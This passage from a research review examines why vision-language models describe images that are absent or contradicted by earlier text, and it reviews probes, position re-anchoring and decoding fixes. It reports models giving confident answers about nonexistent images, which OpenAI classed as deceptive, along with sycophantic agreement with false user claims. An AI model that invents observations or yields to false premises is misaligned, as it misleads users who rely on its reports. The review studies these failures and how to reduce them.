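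The ratio also includes correct answers that come from random guessing. Guessing scores about 20% on the first two benchmarks, which have five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four. GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, but only about 57% of the part above chance. The problem is worse for the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, where the questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that scored 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. The scores above chance still show that the text helps a great deal.

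In a separate test, the researchers also told Gemini 3 Pro which dataset the questions came from, and its accuracy without images rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name doesn't describe any particular image, so it probably helped the model use patterns it had learned from the dataset, or even test questions that had leaked into its training data. The instructions in the main experiment named the dataset for all six benchmarks. They also referred to images or video and required an answer, so the accuracy figures don't show how often a model would have admitted that the image was missing.

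To compare models on questions that need the image, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without it, which eliminated 74% to 77% of each benchmark. Some of the removed questions probably did need the image, since three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one right answer on 49% of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, which is worse than random guessing. A score this low is possible because the filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had got wrong without images, so it would score zero if it ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers.

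### Telling the model that the image is missing

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when the researchers told it that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess than when they gave no such notice. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the notice in 23 subjects, better in five, and the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image is present, and can then use patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing. But the notice about the missing image also included an instruction to explain the answer, which could have changed the result. Asking for an explanation without mentioning the missing image would test this. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess may miss some that it can answer without the image.

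### Why the reasoning doesn't reveal the missing image

A reader can't tell from a model's description of a brain scan alone whether the model had a scan. In one reply, Gemini 3 Pro described a large bright area in the left half of the brain and diagnosed a stroke. A model can write such a description because visual tokens support it, or because similar descriptions often follow questions about strokes in its training data.

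Researchers trained a text-only model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it did better than the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations resembled the reference ones and were sometimes indistinguishable from them. The model can't process images, so its descriptions of X-rays must have come from the questions and its training.

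Comparing replies can reveal that a description is invented, even when each reply seems plausible on its own. When researchers asked which tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. Asadi and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with and without the image. If the answers hardly change, the model may not be using the image.

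### Detecting the same behaviour when an image is present

*Mirage Probes* uses this comparison to label each reply given with the image. The researchers called a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image (a similarity above 0.7 on a word-count measure). They called it non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer or expressed uncertainty because the image was missing. They left out unclear cases.

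The researchers then tested whether a probe, a simple classifier, could predict the label from the model's internal activations. To make it harder for the probe to succeed by recognising a question's topic or style, they reworded the questions and trained it on pairs about the same image, where one wording produced a mirage-like reply and the other did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

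| Classifier | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the words of the reply | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Based on internal activations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Based on the change in activations when the image is added | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The activations therefore contain some information about the label beyond the words of the reply, but the advantage is modest, and the paired dataset for Ovis had only 164 examples. The probe in the last row also uses activations from the condition without an image, where a reply is labeled non-mirage-like if it admits that the image is missing. Its much higher scores may partly come from detecting that admission.

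Even a perfect probe would predict only the label, which is an imperfect proxy for whether the model used the image. Suppose a model examines an X-ray, correctly finds no fracture, and gives the same answer without the X-ray because most X-rays show none. The answer would be labeled mirage-like even though the model had used the image. The reverse error is also possible, since a model might admit that it has no image when none is attached but ignore the image when there is one.

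The researchers also suggest that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. To estimate how much the text reveals, they compared the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ after the real question $Q$ with its probability after the uninformative prompt $Q_\emptyset$, "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

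For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The question text therefore tended to make the right answer more likely on MMMU-Pro and less likely on VQA-RAD. From this, the researchers hypothesize that mirages on VQA-RAD more often involve false internal images, but an unhelpful question is not direct evidence of such an image. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the supposed image inside the model and seeing whether the answer changed.

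### OpenAI's missing-image tests

OpenAI tests its models on questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 87% of replies from its earlier reasoning model o3 were classified as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking. When OpenAI announced GPT-5, it described o3's deceptive replies as confident answers about images that did not exist.

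OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on this kind of problem by removing important content, such as images, from requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The low rate suggests that the training worked, at least on a test that resembled it. The GPT-5 family did much worse on Phantom-0, but that test used different questions and grading, and it included versions of GPT-5 with little or no reasoning.

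The improvement did not last in later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives separate results for prompts with strict requirements for the answer's format, such as "Only output an integer," and prompts with lenient ones.

| Model | Strict requirements | Lenient requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 put the required format ahead of reporting that the image was missing. This can explain the difference between its two rates, but not its higher rate under lenient requirements. The comparison with August is less certain because OpenAI described the December measure as whether the model attempted an answer, which may be broader than the August measure.

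A bare integer also differs from a detailed description of an imaginary chart. The user may take the integer as a reading from the chart, but the required format left the model no room to say it was guessing.

### How much of this is carryover

The license plate question mentions a plate but gives no letters or digits, so the model could have carried over the plate from the question but not the number BYR 3342.

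The experiments separate the effects of context and training by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Given the same question about a missing slide, different models described different tissues, so the question can't have determined the tissue. The same models described missing images more often when the prompt included an extra line about attachments, so the context affected whether they answered as if an image were present. The text-only X-ray model gained its new ability by learning regularities in questions and answers, which shows what training can contribute. Naming the dataset involves both context and training, because the name is part of the context but helps the model use something it learned earlier.

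An earlier conversation that mentions specific visual content would test carryover more directly. A user could mention a red car in one conversation and a blue car in another, then ask in both what colour the car in the attached photograph is, without attaching a photograph. If the model's answers matched the colours mentioned earlier, it would have taken them from the context. Phantom-0 can't test this because its questions have no earlier conversation.

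It also does not cover images from an earlier turn. A user might upload a photograph of a red car, then ask about a second photograph that fails to upload. If the model described the second car as red, it could have taken the colour from the first image, or it could have guessed, since red is a common guess. Repeating the test with an unusual colour would help rule out guessing. Software might also delete an old photograph to save space but keep the model's description of it. If the model later claimed to see the photograph, it would be relying on its own earlier text, even if every detail was correct.

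## Why text comes to outweigh the image inside the model

In most of the experiments so far, the image was still in the model's input when the model contradicted it. Four explanations for this compete, and they lead to different predictions:

- The image becomes harder to reach as text accumulates. Any text between the image and the question should then lower accuracy, even if it has nothing to do with the picture.
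- The text already contains the detail that the question asks about, so the model no longer needs the image. Only text with that detail should then have this effect, however short it is.
- The model favours words that fit what it has already written. Errors should then come sooner when the text leaves little that is both new and visible to add.
- The model recognises what an image shows only in its later layers, too late to affect some of the earlier processing. The same information should then have a different effect as a picture than as a word.

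More than one of these explanations can be true. The attention heads that copy a false number from a request show how text can affect the answer, but not why the image doesn't outweigh that text.

### Distance between the image and the question

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Images in Sight*, kept the image and the question fixed and put up to 32,768 tokens of unrelated essays between them. They call the resulting error visual evidence drift, meaning that the answer moves away from the visual detail the question requires, although the image is still in the context. In one example, a model correctly reads the warning "Tongue in cheek" in the subtitle of a newspaper article. When a long passage of text separates the image from the question, it answers "Sign in protest", which comes from the headline.

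The essays contain no answers to the questions, so drift is not itself context carryover. But a model that reads the image less reliably has weaker evidence against a false statement elsewhere in its context.

A longer passage adds tokens that compete for attention and also moves the question further from the image. To separate these effects, the researchers kept the passage the same and changed how much of it came before the image. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, InternVL3-2B scored 79.6% with no passage, 70.6% with the whole passage before the image, and 50.0% with the whole passage after it. For this model, where the text was placed mattered more than how much there was. The comparison doesn't completely isolate distance, because text placed before the image can also change how the model represents the image.

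A third experiment changed the distance without adding any text. These models encode position by rotating each query and key vector through angles that depend on where the token stands in the sequence. If $\bar q_m$ and $\bar k_n$ are the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$ before rotation, the score that determines the attention weight is

$$s_{m,n} = \frac{\bar q_m^{\top} R(n-m)\, \bar k_n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

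where $R(n-m)$ is the rotation for the distance between them. Changing the position numbers therefore changes the match between a question and an image even when every token stays the same. The score does not always fall as the distance grows.

InternVL3-2B lost 11.2 points on POPE when the researchers numbered the question as if it came about 8,000 tokens later, but 0.4 points when they moved only the image's keys back by the same distance. The first change separates the question from everything before it, including the instructions, so most of that loss may have little to do with the image. A shift of about 24,000 tokens gave clearer results on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs. All four models lost accuracy under both changes, and LLaVA lost about six points under each.

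### Moving the image closer

If distance causes part of the loss, restoring the usual distance should recover it. Xu and colleagues' method, Visual Position Re-Anchoring, does this after the model has processed the image and the passage but before it processes the question. The model has already stored a key for each visual token, and the method rotates each of these keys further:

$$\tilde k_n = R(\delta)\, k_n$$

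The new key is the one the token would have had at position $n+\delta$. The method sets $\delta$ to the distance the passage adds, so the image appears as close to the question as it would without the passage. The passage stays available to the model. The table shows scores out of 100 with the longest passage.

| Model and test | No passage | Passage after image | With repositioning | Share of loss recovered |
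|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | 79.6 | 37.6 | 71.6 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DocVQA (documents) | 93.5 | 52.6 | 76.8 | 59% |
| InternVL3-2B, POPE | 79.6 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE | 85.8 | 51.6 | 63.4 | 35% |

Across ten models and ten tests, repositioning the image improved 97 of 100 scores. Moving it too far removed the benefit. Averaged over six models, accuracy on POPE was 62.9% without repositioning, 77.4% when the method removed exactly the added distance, and 54.5% when it moved the image 1.5 times that distance, which can place it after the question.

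Distance therefore causes some of the loss, but perhaps mainly because such distances were rare in training. The developers of Qwen2.5-VL trained it on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, which probably included few questions so far from their image. Qwen3-VL's training used sequences eight times as long, and its 8B instruction-tuned version scored 80.4 on DocVQA after the same passage. Xu and colleagues don't claim to separate the effect of unfamiliar positions from that of the rotation itself.

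One result fits neither account. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, fell from 76.6% to 26.6% after only 1,024 tokens of text, and at that length repositioning lowered accuracy further. The researchers could not identify a single cause.

### Attention weights as evidence

Attention to the image fell along with accuracy in these experiments. On POPE questions, the share of attention on visual tokens fell from 11.08% to 1.51% in LLaVA and from 5.74% to 1.38% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These declines alone do not establish that reduced attention to the image caused the wrong answers.

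The evidence for individual questions is much weaker. On TextVQA, repositioning raised LLaVA's average attention to the image from 3.55% to 12.05%, and in the main test it raised the model's score from 29.8 to 55.4. But scores were only slightly more likely to improve on the questions where attention rose most. The correlation was 0.17 for LLaVA, 0.24 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.37 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a linear relationship would account for 3% to 13% of the variation.

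Attention weights are only loosely connected to a token's influence on the answer, for several reasons. An attention head passes on the product of a weight and a value vector, so a large weight on a value vector near zero has little effect. Later layers can cancel what a head contributes. Visual information can also reach the answer through text tokens that picked it up earlier, even if the model is not attending to the image at that moment. *CausalPrune* (2026), a paper on removing unneeded visual tokens, shows within its mathematical model that attention weights are a biased estimate of how much a token matters, because they also reflect incidental associations between tokens.

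Measurements of attention during self-checking, where similar attention went with very different accuracy, should be interpreted with caution. A stronger method is to intervene and measure how the answer changes. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* does this by deleting all the visual tokens at different points in the response.

### When the text already contains the detail

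*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* reports a more selective intervention, called attention knockout. From a chosen point onward, the researchers set the attention weights from new tokens to visual tokens to zero in every head and rescaled the remaining weights. The model kept everything it had already computed, including any visual information stored at text positions. They measured the cost as

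$$\text{knockout loss} = \text{accuracy with access} - \text{accuracy after the cut}$$

Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-VL-32B with generated scenes of coloured shapes. One question asked which quarter of the picture contained the only red triangle, and the next asked how many blue objects were in that quarter. The first answer, "lower right", is correct but doesn't mention the colours needed to answer the second question.

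When Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave only a final answer, cutting off its access to the image at the start of the answer did not measurably lower its accuracy, because it had already extracted the information it needed while processing the question. When it reasoned step by step, the same cut lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points on a simpler counting task, depending on the technical settings of the run. This loss disappeared when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but made the model answer immediately, so the instruction itself was not the cause.

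The loss depended on how much the model had written when it lost access to the image. Cutting access just before the model named the first colour it needed caused a loss of 16.7 points, while cutting it just after the text contained enough to give the count caused no loss. Replacing the stored image states with those of a scene that had a different correct count moved the model's answers toward the new count before it had written the colours, but had no measurable effect afterwards.

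This second result closely resembles carryover, because the model continued from text that no longer matched the image states. It only partly resembles the VisualSwap experiments, because the text positions still held information from the old image, whereas in VisualSwap the model recomputed everything with the new one.

The later cut also came further into the response, when the answer might already have been determined, so the timing alone can't establish that writing the colours made the image unnecessary. A separate experiment with supplied text is better evidence. The researchers gave the model an earlier question and reply, 95 tokens in all, in which the reply listed either the colours and shapes in the quarter or only the shapes. Cutting access to the image lowered accuracy when the reply left out the colours, but had almost no effect when it listed them. Both replies were correct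 and equally long, so the difference came from their content. InternVL3-14B showed the same pattern.

*Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026) also found that in dialogues of several turns, a model's earlier text could replace the stored image for facts the text had stated, but less so for other facts. If a model is shown a clock and doesn't mention the time, its replies are of little help when the user later asks what time the clock showed.

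### The same words with a different history

The text so far doesn't fully determine how much a model still depends on the image. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the researchers replayed the first 64 tokens of a response with the question tokens either able or unable to attend to the image. They then blocked the rest of the response from attending to the image. They repeated this with openings the model had originally written under each condition. The table gives percent accuracy.

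| Original opening written | Question's access during replay | No cut | Cut after 64 tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With question access | Allowed | 87 | 81 | 6 |
| With question access | Blocked | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Without question access | Allowed | 83 | 67 | 16 |
| Without question access | Blocked | 69 | 33 | 36 |

Within each pair of rows the 64 tokens are identical, but the loss is 8 or 20 points larger when the question had no access to the image. This is probably because the question tokens store visual information that the words themselves don't contain, as Guo and colleagues found when they tested several questions about one image. The experiment can't identify which stored states cause the difference.

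The 8-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 15, so its size is uncertain. One of the accuracies compared in the 20-point difference is 33%, which a model would also get by always giving the same number. In 43 of the 67 errors in that condition, the model claimed that the object from the first question was the only one in its quarter. Because the model mostly made this one mistake, the 36-point loss is a poor measure of how much visual information remained. The researchers did not repeat the replay on InternVL3-14B, where the effect of question access appeared only at the start of the answer.

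The balance also depends on the kind of image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the internal states of image or text tokens with those from a different picture. With natural photographs, visual information moved into the text tokens in the intermediate layers, after which changing the image tokens no longer affected the answer. With synthetic images, the image tokens continued to determine the answer through all the layers. The results on coloured shapes may therefore overstate how many layers need direct access to the image when it is an ordinary photograph.

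### The pressure to add something new

Models invent more objects late in a long description than early in it. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (ICCV 2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues attribute this to context rather than to the usual explanation, that errors accumulate with length. In their account, a model tends to produce text that is consistent with what it has already written, doesn't repeat it, and makes the description complete. Once it has mentioned everything it can recognise, it adds plausible objects that aren't in the image.

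To separate context from length, they recorded where each invented object appeared as a fraction of the response:

$$\text{position score} = \frac{\text{position of the object's word}}{\text{length of the response}}$$

They then tested two changes on 500 photographs with three models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. The first cropped each picture to about a third of its area, which left fewer objects to describe. The second put two sentences describing the picture in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the response, and increasing the number of descriptive sentences in the prompt made them appear earlier still. If only the length of the response mattered, neither change should have had this effect.

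Cropping is a cleaner test than adding sentences. Added sentences make the whole context longer before the response begins, so that test doesn't rule out an effect of total length. They also change the task, because a request for other details asks the model to go beyond the obvious contents of the picture. But a crop can cut through objects or hide useful surroundings, which makes recognition harder. The score records only where errors occur, so an earlier position doesn't mean more errors.

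The text did not supply most of the invented objects. The researchers gave each model five different prompts for the same image and counted how often it invented each object. Only about 30% of the invented mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. A kitchen scene, for instance, might lead a model to report the same nonexistent cup whatever the prompt's wording. The preceding text seems to affect when a model starts inventing objects, while the model's training and the image seem to affect which objects it invents. If the text contains a false statement, the same pressure for consistency could also favour details that fit it, but this experiment supplied only true descriptions.

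The study's evidence on attention is correlational. Within a response, the model's patterns of attention across the image were more similar for invented objects than for real ones, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model had no particular region to look at. This similarity helped detect errors, but the total share of attention on the image did not, scoring 44.9 for LLaVA-1.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect detection.

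### Slow recognition of images

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested how models respond to a false statement about a fact they otherwise get right. For example, a prompt might contain the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by a question about its location that either names the tower or shows a photograph of it. They used only cases in which the model could identify the subject and gave the correct fact when the false statement was left out.

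When the question showed a picture instead of naming the subject, models generally followed the false statement less often and gave the learned fact more often. The table shows how often, in percent, they gave the learned answer about who made a work of art.

| Model | Work named | Work pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.56 | 37.41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.10 | 6.67 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 25.93 | 74.54 |
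| Ministral-3-14B | 37.40 | 84.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.95 | 52.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24.24 | 63.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.52 | 24.45 |

This question had one of the largest gaps. For celebrities' birth years, the difference was at most about three points in any model. Not every model followed the text about named subjects. Ministral-3-8B gave the learned country for 88.76% of named buildings. Gemma-3-27B had no substantial gap in the expected direction on any type of question. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the larger Qwen and Ministral models still had a gap.

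The proposed explanation depends on the order of processing. Feed-forward components in the early and middle layers add learned facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's real location, to the representation of a subject. When the prompt names the subject, the name's tokens attend to the false statement early enough to weaken this recall. A picture takes more layers to become recognisable as the tower, and by then the recall has already happened.

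Three interventions on the smallest model of each family support this account. Switching off some feed-forward components made the models favour the learned fact less, mainly when the subject was pictured. Preventing a name's tokens from attending to the false statement made the learned answer more likely, and restoring the original feed-forward outputs largely cancelled the change. Finally, the researchers took image representations from late layers, where recognition was complete, and inserted them into the first layer. The models then gave the learned answer less often, at close to the rate for named subjects.

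This is good evidence that slow recognition matters, but here it protects the model from false text. The model recognizes the image too late for it to suppress a learned fact, so the model answers from its training rather than from the context. The questions also concern facts that a photograph doesn't show, such as who painted a picture. The experiments did not include false claims about something visible, such as the colour of a kite, which would test whether visual evidence arrives too late to correct the text.

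False information paired with an image can still change a model's answer. When the prompt showed a picture with the statement "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo" and the question repeated that picture, the models gave the learned answer less often. The effect was weaker when the question used a different photograph of the same subject. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap between names and pictures.

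### How the explanations compare

The four studies differ in what they changed and what they only observed, and they cover quite different models.

| Explanation | What the researchers changed | Models used for these changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Amount and place of the text; position numbers alone | Ten models, 2B to 8B; four for position numbers |
| Detail already in the text | Access to the image; stored image states; content of supplied text | Qwen2.5-VL-32B; InternVL3-14B for some tests |
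| Pressure to add something new | Area of the picture; description in the prompt | Three models from 2023, mostly around 7B |
| Slow recognition | Feed-forward components; attention to the text; image representations | Three models, 7B to 12B |

Earlier results help to choose between these explanations in particular cases. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, a single false description lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy far more than an unrelated exchange of similar length did. Distance can't explain that difference, but the content of the text can. In the drift experiment, the essays contained nothing that could replace the image, so distance can explain their effect but content can't.

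The effects of content and consistency are harder to separate. When Fan and colleagues deleted the sentences that supported an old answer, models mostly stopped giving it. This would happen if models took their facts from the text, but also if they kept their answers consistent with their earlier statements. Presenting the same false observation either as the model's own or as someone else's unreliable note could distinguish the two explanations. If only consistency mattered, the note should have little effect.

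Most of these interventions require access to a model's internal states, so researchers can't run them on closed commercial models. Even among open models, a pattern found in a smaller model may not hold for a larger one of the same family, as the result for Gemma-3-27B shows.

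## What reduces carryover and what it costs

Users can try to reduce carryover by changing what the conversation contains. Developers with access to the model itself can also adjust its next-word probabilities, alter its internal states or train it on misleading conversations. Most of these remedies make the model rely less on its context, so they can also remove information the answer needs.

### Changing the conversation

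The simplest remedy is to ask the question in a fresh conversation. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of this in their basic comparison, for cases where the false content is in the history and the question is neutral. A fresh conversation works less well when the question itself contains the false content, because the user repeats it in the new conversation.

A fresh conversation also discards true statements. IDEFICS, one of the weaker models in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, answered 40.94% of the questions correctly when they were asked alone and 73.68% when they followed an accurate description. Removing correct earlier text can therefore lower accuracy most for models that are poor at interpreting images.

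A shortened history keeps some of the benefits of the full one, and agents in interactive tasks generally did best with about four turns. But keeping the last four turns won't remove a false statement in the latest one. Fan and colleagues' deletions showed that removing the sentences that support a false answer matters more than how much text is removed.

*FPCO-Dialog* (2026) provides indirect evidence about the effect of conversation length. Its conversations have three questions with true premises, followed by seven with false ones. Ten of the 20 models corrected the false premise less often on the last of these seven questions than on the first, by more than five percentage points. The largest drop was 15.93 points. A shorter history might help those ten models, but the benchmark didn't test this by deleting earlier turns.

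Sending the image again after the false statement would put its visual tokens closer to the question. This could help, since moving an image's position closer to the question recovered much of the accuracy lost to long unrelated passages. However, the second copy's tokens could be influenced by the false statement before them, and extra visual tokens can lower accuracy by themselves.

The table compares the four simple measures. The figures come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the measures.

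| Measure | What researchers have measured | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 71.24% alone and 14.96% after a false description | How much useful context the user would have to supply again |
| Shortened history | Agents generally did best with about four turns | Whether cutting old turns removes the false statement in an ordinary conversation |
| Image supplied again | None of the experiments described here isolates this | Whether a second copy counteracts false text |
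| User's request to look again | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking rose from 34.1% to 85.4% after an image swap, but a similar instruction lowered LLaVA-1.5 from 14.96% to 13.41% after a false description | Whether newer models recover as well when the false statement came from the user |

A more elaborate instruction can help when the user is pressing a false claim. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced VIPER, a prompt designed to filter out social pressure and direct the model back to visual features. VIPER substantially reduced agreement with false claims, but some failures remained, particularly when the pressure seemed to come from an expert. The study concludes that prompting alone is not enough.

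Balanced solved examples can also make larger models rely more on the picture, but they lengthen the prompt considerably.

### Blending two predictions

Zhong and colleagues' method, Residual Visual Decoding, keeps the conversation but reduces its influence on each word of the answer. The model scores every possible next token twice, once with the full context and once with only the image and the current question. If $\ell$ is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, the method uses

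$$\ell_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(I,H,Q) + \alpha\,\ell(I,Q)$$

Both scores also take account of the answer written so far. When $\alpha$ is 0, the model answers as usual, and when it is 1, the model ignores the history. After conversion to probabilities, the blend is

$$p_{\text{final}} \propto p(I,H,Q)^{1-\alpha}\; p(I,Q)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose a picture shows blue trousers, an earlier reply called them red, and the only possible answers are "blue" and "red". The probabilities in this example are invented.

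| Prediction | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Image, history and question | 80% | 20% |
| Image and question | 10% | 90% |
| Blend with $\alpha = 0.5$ | 40% | 60% |

With the full context, the model favours red by 4 to 1, but with the image alone, it favours blue by 9 to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the method takes the square root of each ratio, giving 2 to 1 for red and 3 to 1 for blue, which combine to give 3 to 2 for blue. The answer changes from red to blue once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.39.

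A fixed $\alpha$ would also weaken the history when the question depends on it. Zhong and colleagues therefore adjust $\alpha$ for each token according to how much the image affects the prediction. They make a third prediction from the question alone and measure how far it differs from the prediction with the image, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\tau = \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(I,Q)\,\|\,p(Q)\big), \qquad \alpha = \min(\beta\tau,\,1)$$

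The divergence averages how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no possible tokens. The main tests use $\beta = 2$.

If the model in the trousers example would guess red and blue equally often without the image, then $\tau$ is about 0.147 and $\alpha$ is about 0.294, so the blend still gives red a probability of 58%. The method has weakened the false statement but hasn't corrected the answer. A larger $\beta$ would correct it but would also weaken the history on other questions.

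The results on MMHalSnowball show a similar partial correction. For the memory test in the last two columns, the researchers inserted a random six-digit number into the earlier reply as the name of the image's provider, then asked the model who provided the image. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, blended | Flip rate, usual | Flip rate, blended | Memory, usual | Memory, blended |
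|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 14.96 | 32.84 | 78.21 | 53.52 | 92.84 | 91.54 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.82 | 22.54 | 86.63 | 39.15 | 96.82 | 90.85 |
| ShareGPT4V | 15.91 | 37.50 | 77.18 | 48.79 | 95.22 | 94.52 |

Zhong and colleagues state that the method mitigates more than 24% of the snowballed errors. This matches the smallest of the three drops in flip rate, 24.69 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5, which is about 32% of that model's original flips. The method recovered between 28% and 39% of the accuracy lost to the false descriptions. A method that contrasts the real image with a distorted one helped much less, raising LLaVA-1.5's accuracy only to 17.29%.

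Reducing flips did not always raise accuracy by as much. mPLUG-Owl2's flip rate fell by 47 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only 15. On at least 14% of all questions, it had answered correctly when given the question alone but now gave a wrong answer other than the planted one.

The memory test suggests that little of the history was lost, but it is an easy case. The image is irrelevant to a six-digit number, so $\tau$ should be small and the history should keep most of its weight. A question that requires both the image and the history, such as whether the person the user named earlier is on the left, would be harder. The image could then strongly affect the prediction, which would reduce the weight of the history that identifies the person.

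*Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs* (2026) addresses this weakness by estimating how well the image supports each earlier turn. It uses these estimates to coordinate three predictions, so a well-supported turn can keep its influence. In its tests, the method resisted misleading histories better than Residual Visual Decoding and was more accurate when the history was true.

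### Returning visual features to the model

Switching off the attention heads that copy a false number removes information from the model's internal states. Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification, which Jiang and colleagues proposed with the MM-Snowball benchmark, instead adds visual information back during processing. It then blends the output scores using essentially the same formula as Residual Visual Decoding.

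The method first checks how uncertain the model is about the next token. At a given layer, it converts the model's internal state into probabilities $p(w)$ for the tokens $w$ in its vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and computes

$$U = \frac{-\sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}} p(w)\log p(w)}{\log |\mathcal{V}|}$$

$U$ is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when every token is equally likely. If $U$ exceeds a set threshold, the method compares the internal state $h$ with each visual token $v_j$ and makes a weighted mixture of these tokens. It then replaces part of the output of the layer's feed-forward component, $F(h)$, with this mixture:

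$$\Delta(h) = \sum_j \phi(h \cdot v_j)\,v_j, \qquad \tilde F(h) = (1-\lambda)F(h) + \lambda\,\Delta(h)$$

The function $\phi$ turns the comparisons into weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much visual information to add. No training is needed.

The uncertainty check may miss important cases of carryover, because a false statement can make a model confident in a wrong word, and the method doesn't add visual information when confidence is high. The method also chooses visual tokens based on the model's current internal state, which the false statement may already have changed.

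### Why the gains are so small on MM-Snowball

Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on 2,000 six-turn dialogues. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. RVD stands for Residual Visual Decoding and CAVR for Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification.

| Model and method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.35 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33.10 |
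| with RVD | 60.25 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 32.95 |
| with CAVR | 61.75 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 35.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.30 | 32.75 | 8.60 | 3.15 | 46.90 |
| with RVD | 51.80 | 32.80 | 8.95 | 3.30 | 47.20 |
| with CAVR | 51.65 | 33.05 | 9.15 | 3.50 | 47.85 |

Jiang and colleagues claim that their method significantly flattens the decline over the conversation. At turn 5, their method gave Qwen2.5-VL seven more correct answers out of 2,000, and RVD gave three more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

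Turn 1 gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. There is no history yet, so both of RVD's predictions use the same input and the method should change nothing. Its scores still differ from the usual ones by 1.10 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.50 for Qwen2.5-VL. Scores near zero vary less by chance, but the gains at turn 5 are too small to show that either method works at that turn.

CAVR's largest gain was 2.15 points, for LLaVA-1.5 at turn 6, after the user had asked the model to look again. DeCo, designed for single questions, did almost as well, with 35.15%. Jiang and colleagues report that removing either part of CAVR lowered accuracy, but the total gain is too small to tell how much each part contributed.

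The wording of the questions probably explains much of the contrast with MMHalSnowball, where most questions are neutral. The question at turn 5 of MM-Snowball assumes the false content, so it affects both predictions, and no value of $\alpha$ can remove that effect. At turn 4, it is unclear what "it" in the question refers to without the history.

The adaptive weight can make this worse. If the model relies mainly on the text to answer a question about what it means that something is red, adding the image hardly changes its prediction. This makes $\tau$ small, so the misleading history keeps most of its influence.

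Asking the turn 5 question without a history, a comparison missing from MM-Snowball, would test this explanation. If accuracy were also near 3%, the blending method would have had almost nothing useful to add. If it were much higher, the problem would be how the method sets $\alpha$.

Rewriting the question could help where removing the history can't. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Zhao and colleagues that neutralises the user's wording before adjusting the output probabilities. The method reduced agreement with false claims without lowering performance on neutral questions. In the waterlily example, such rewriting would remove the word "four". A false premise about an object's existence would be harder to remove, because the rewritten question would have to ask whether the object is there.

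### Training on misleading conversations

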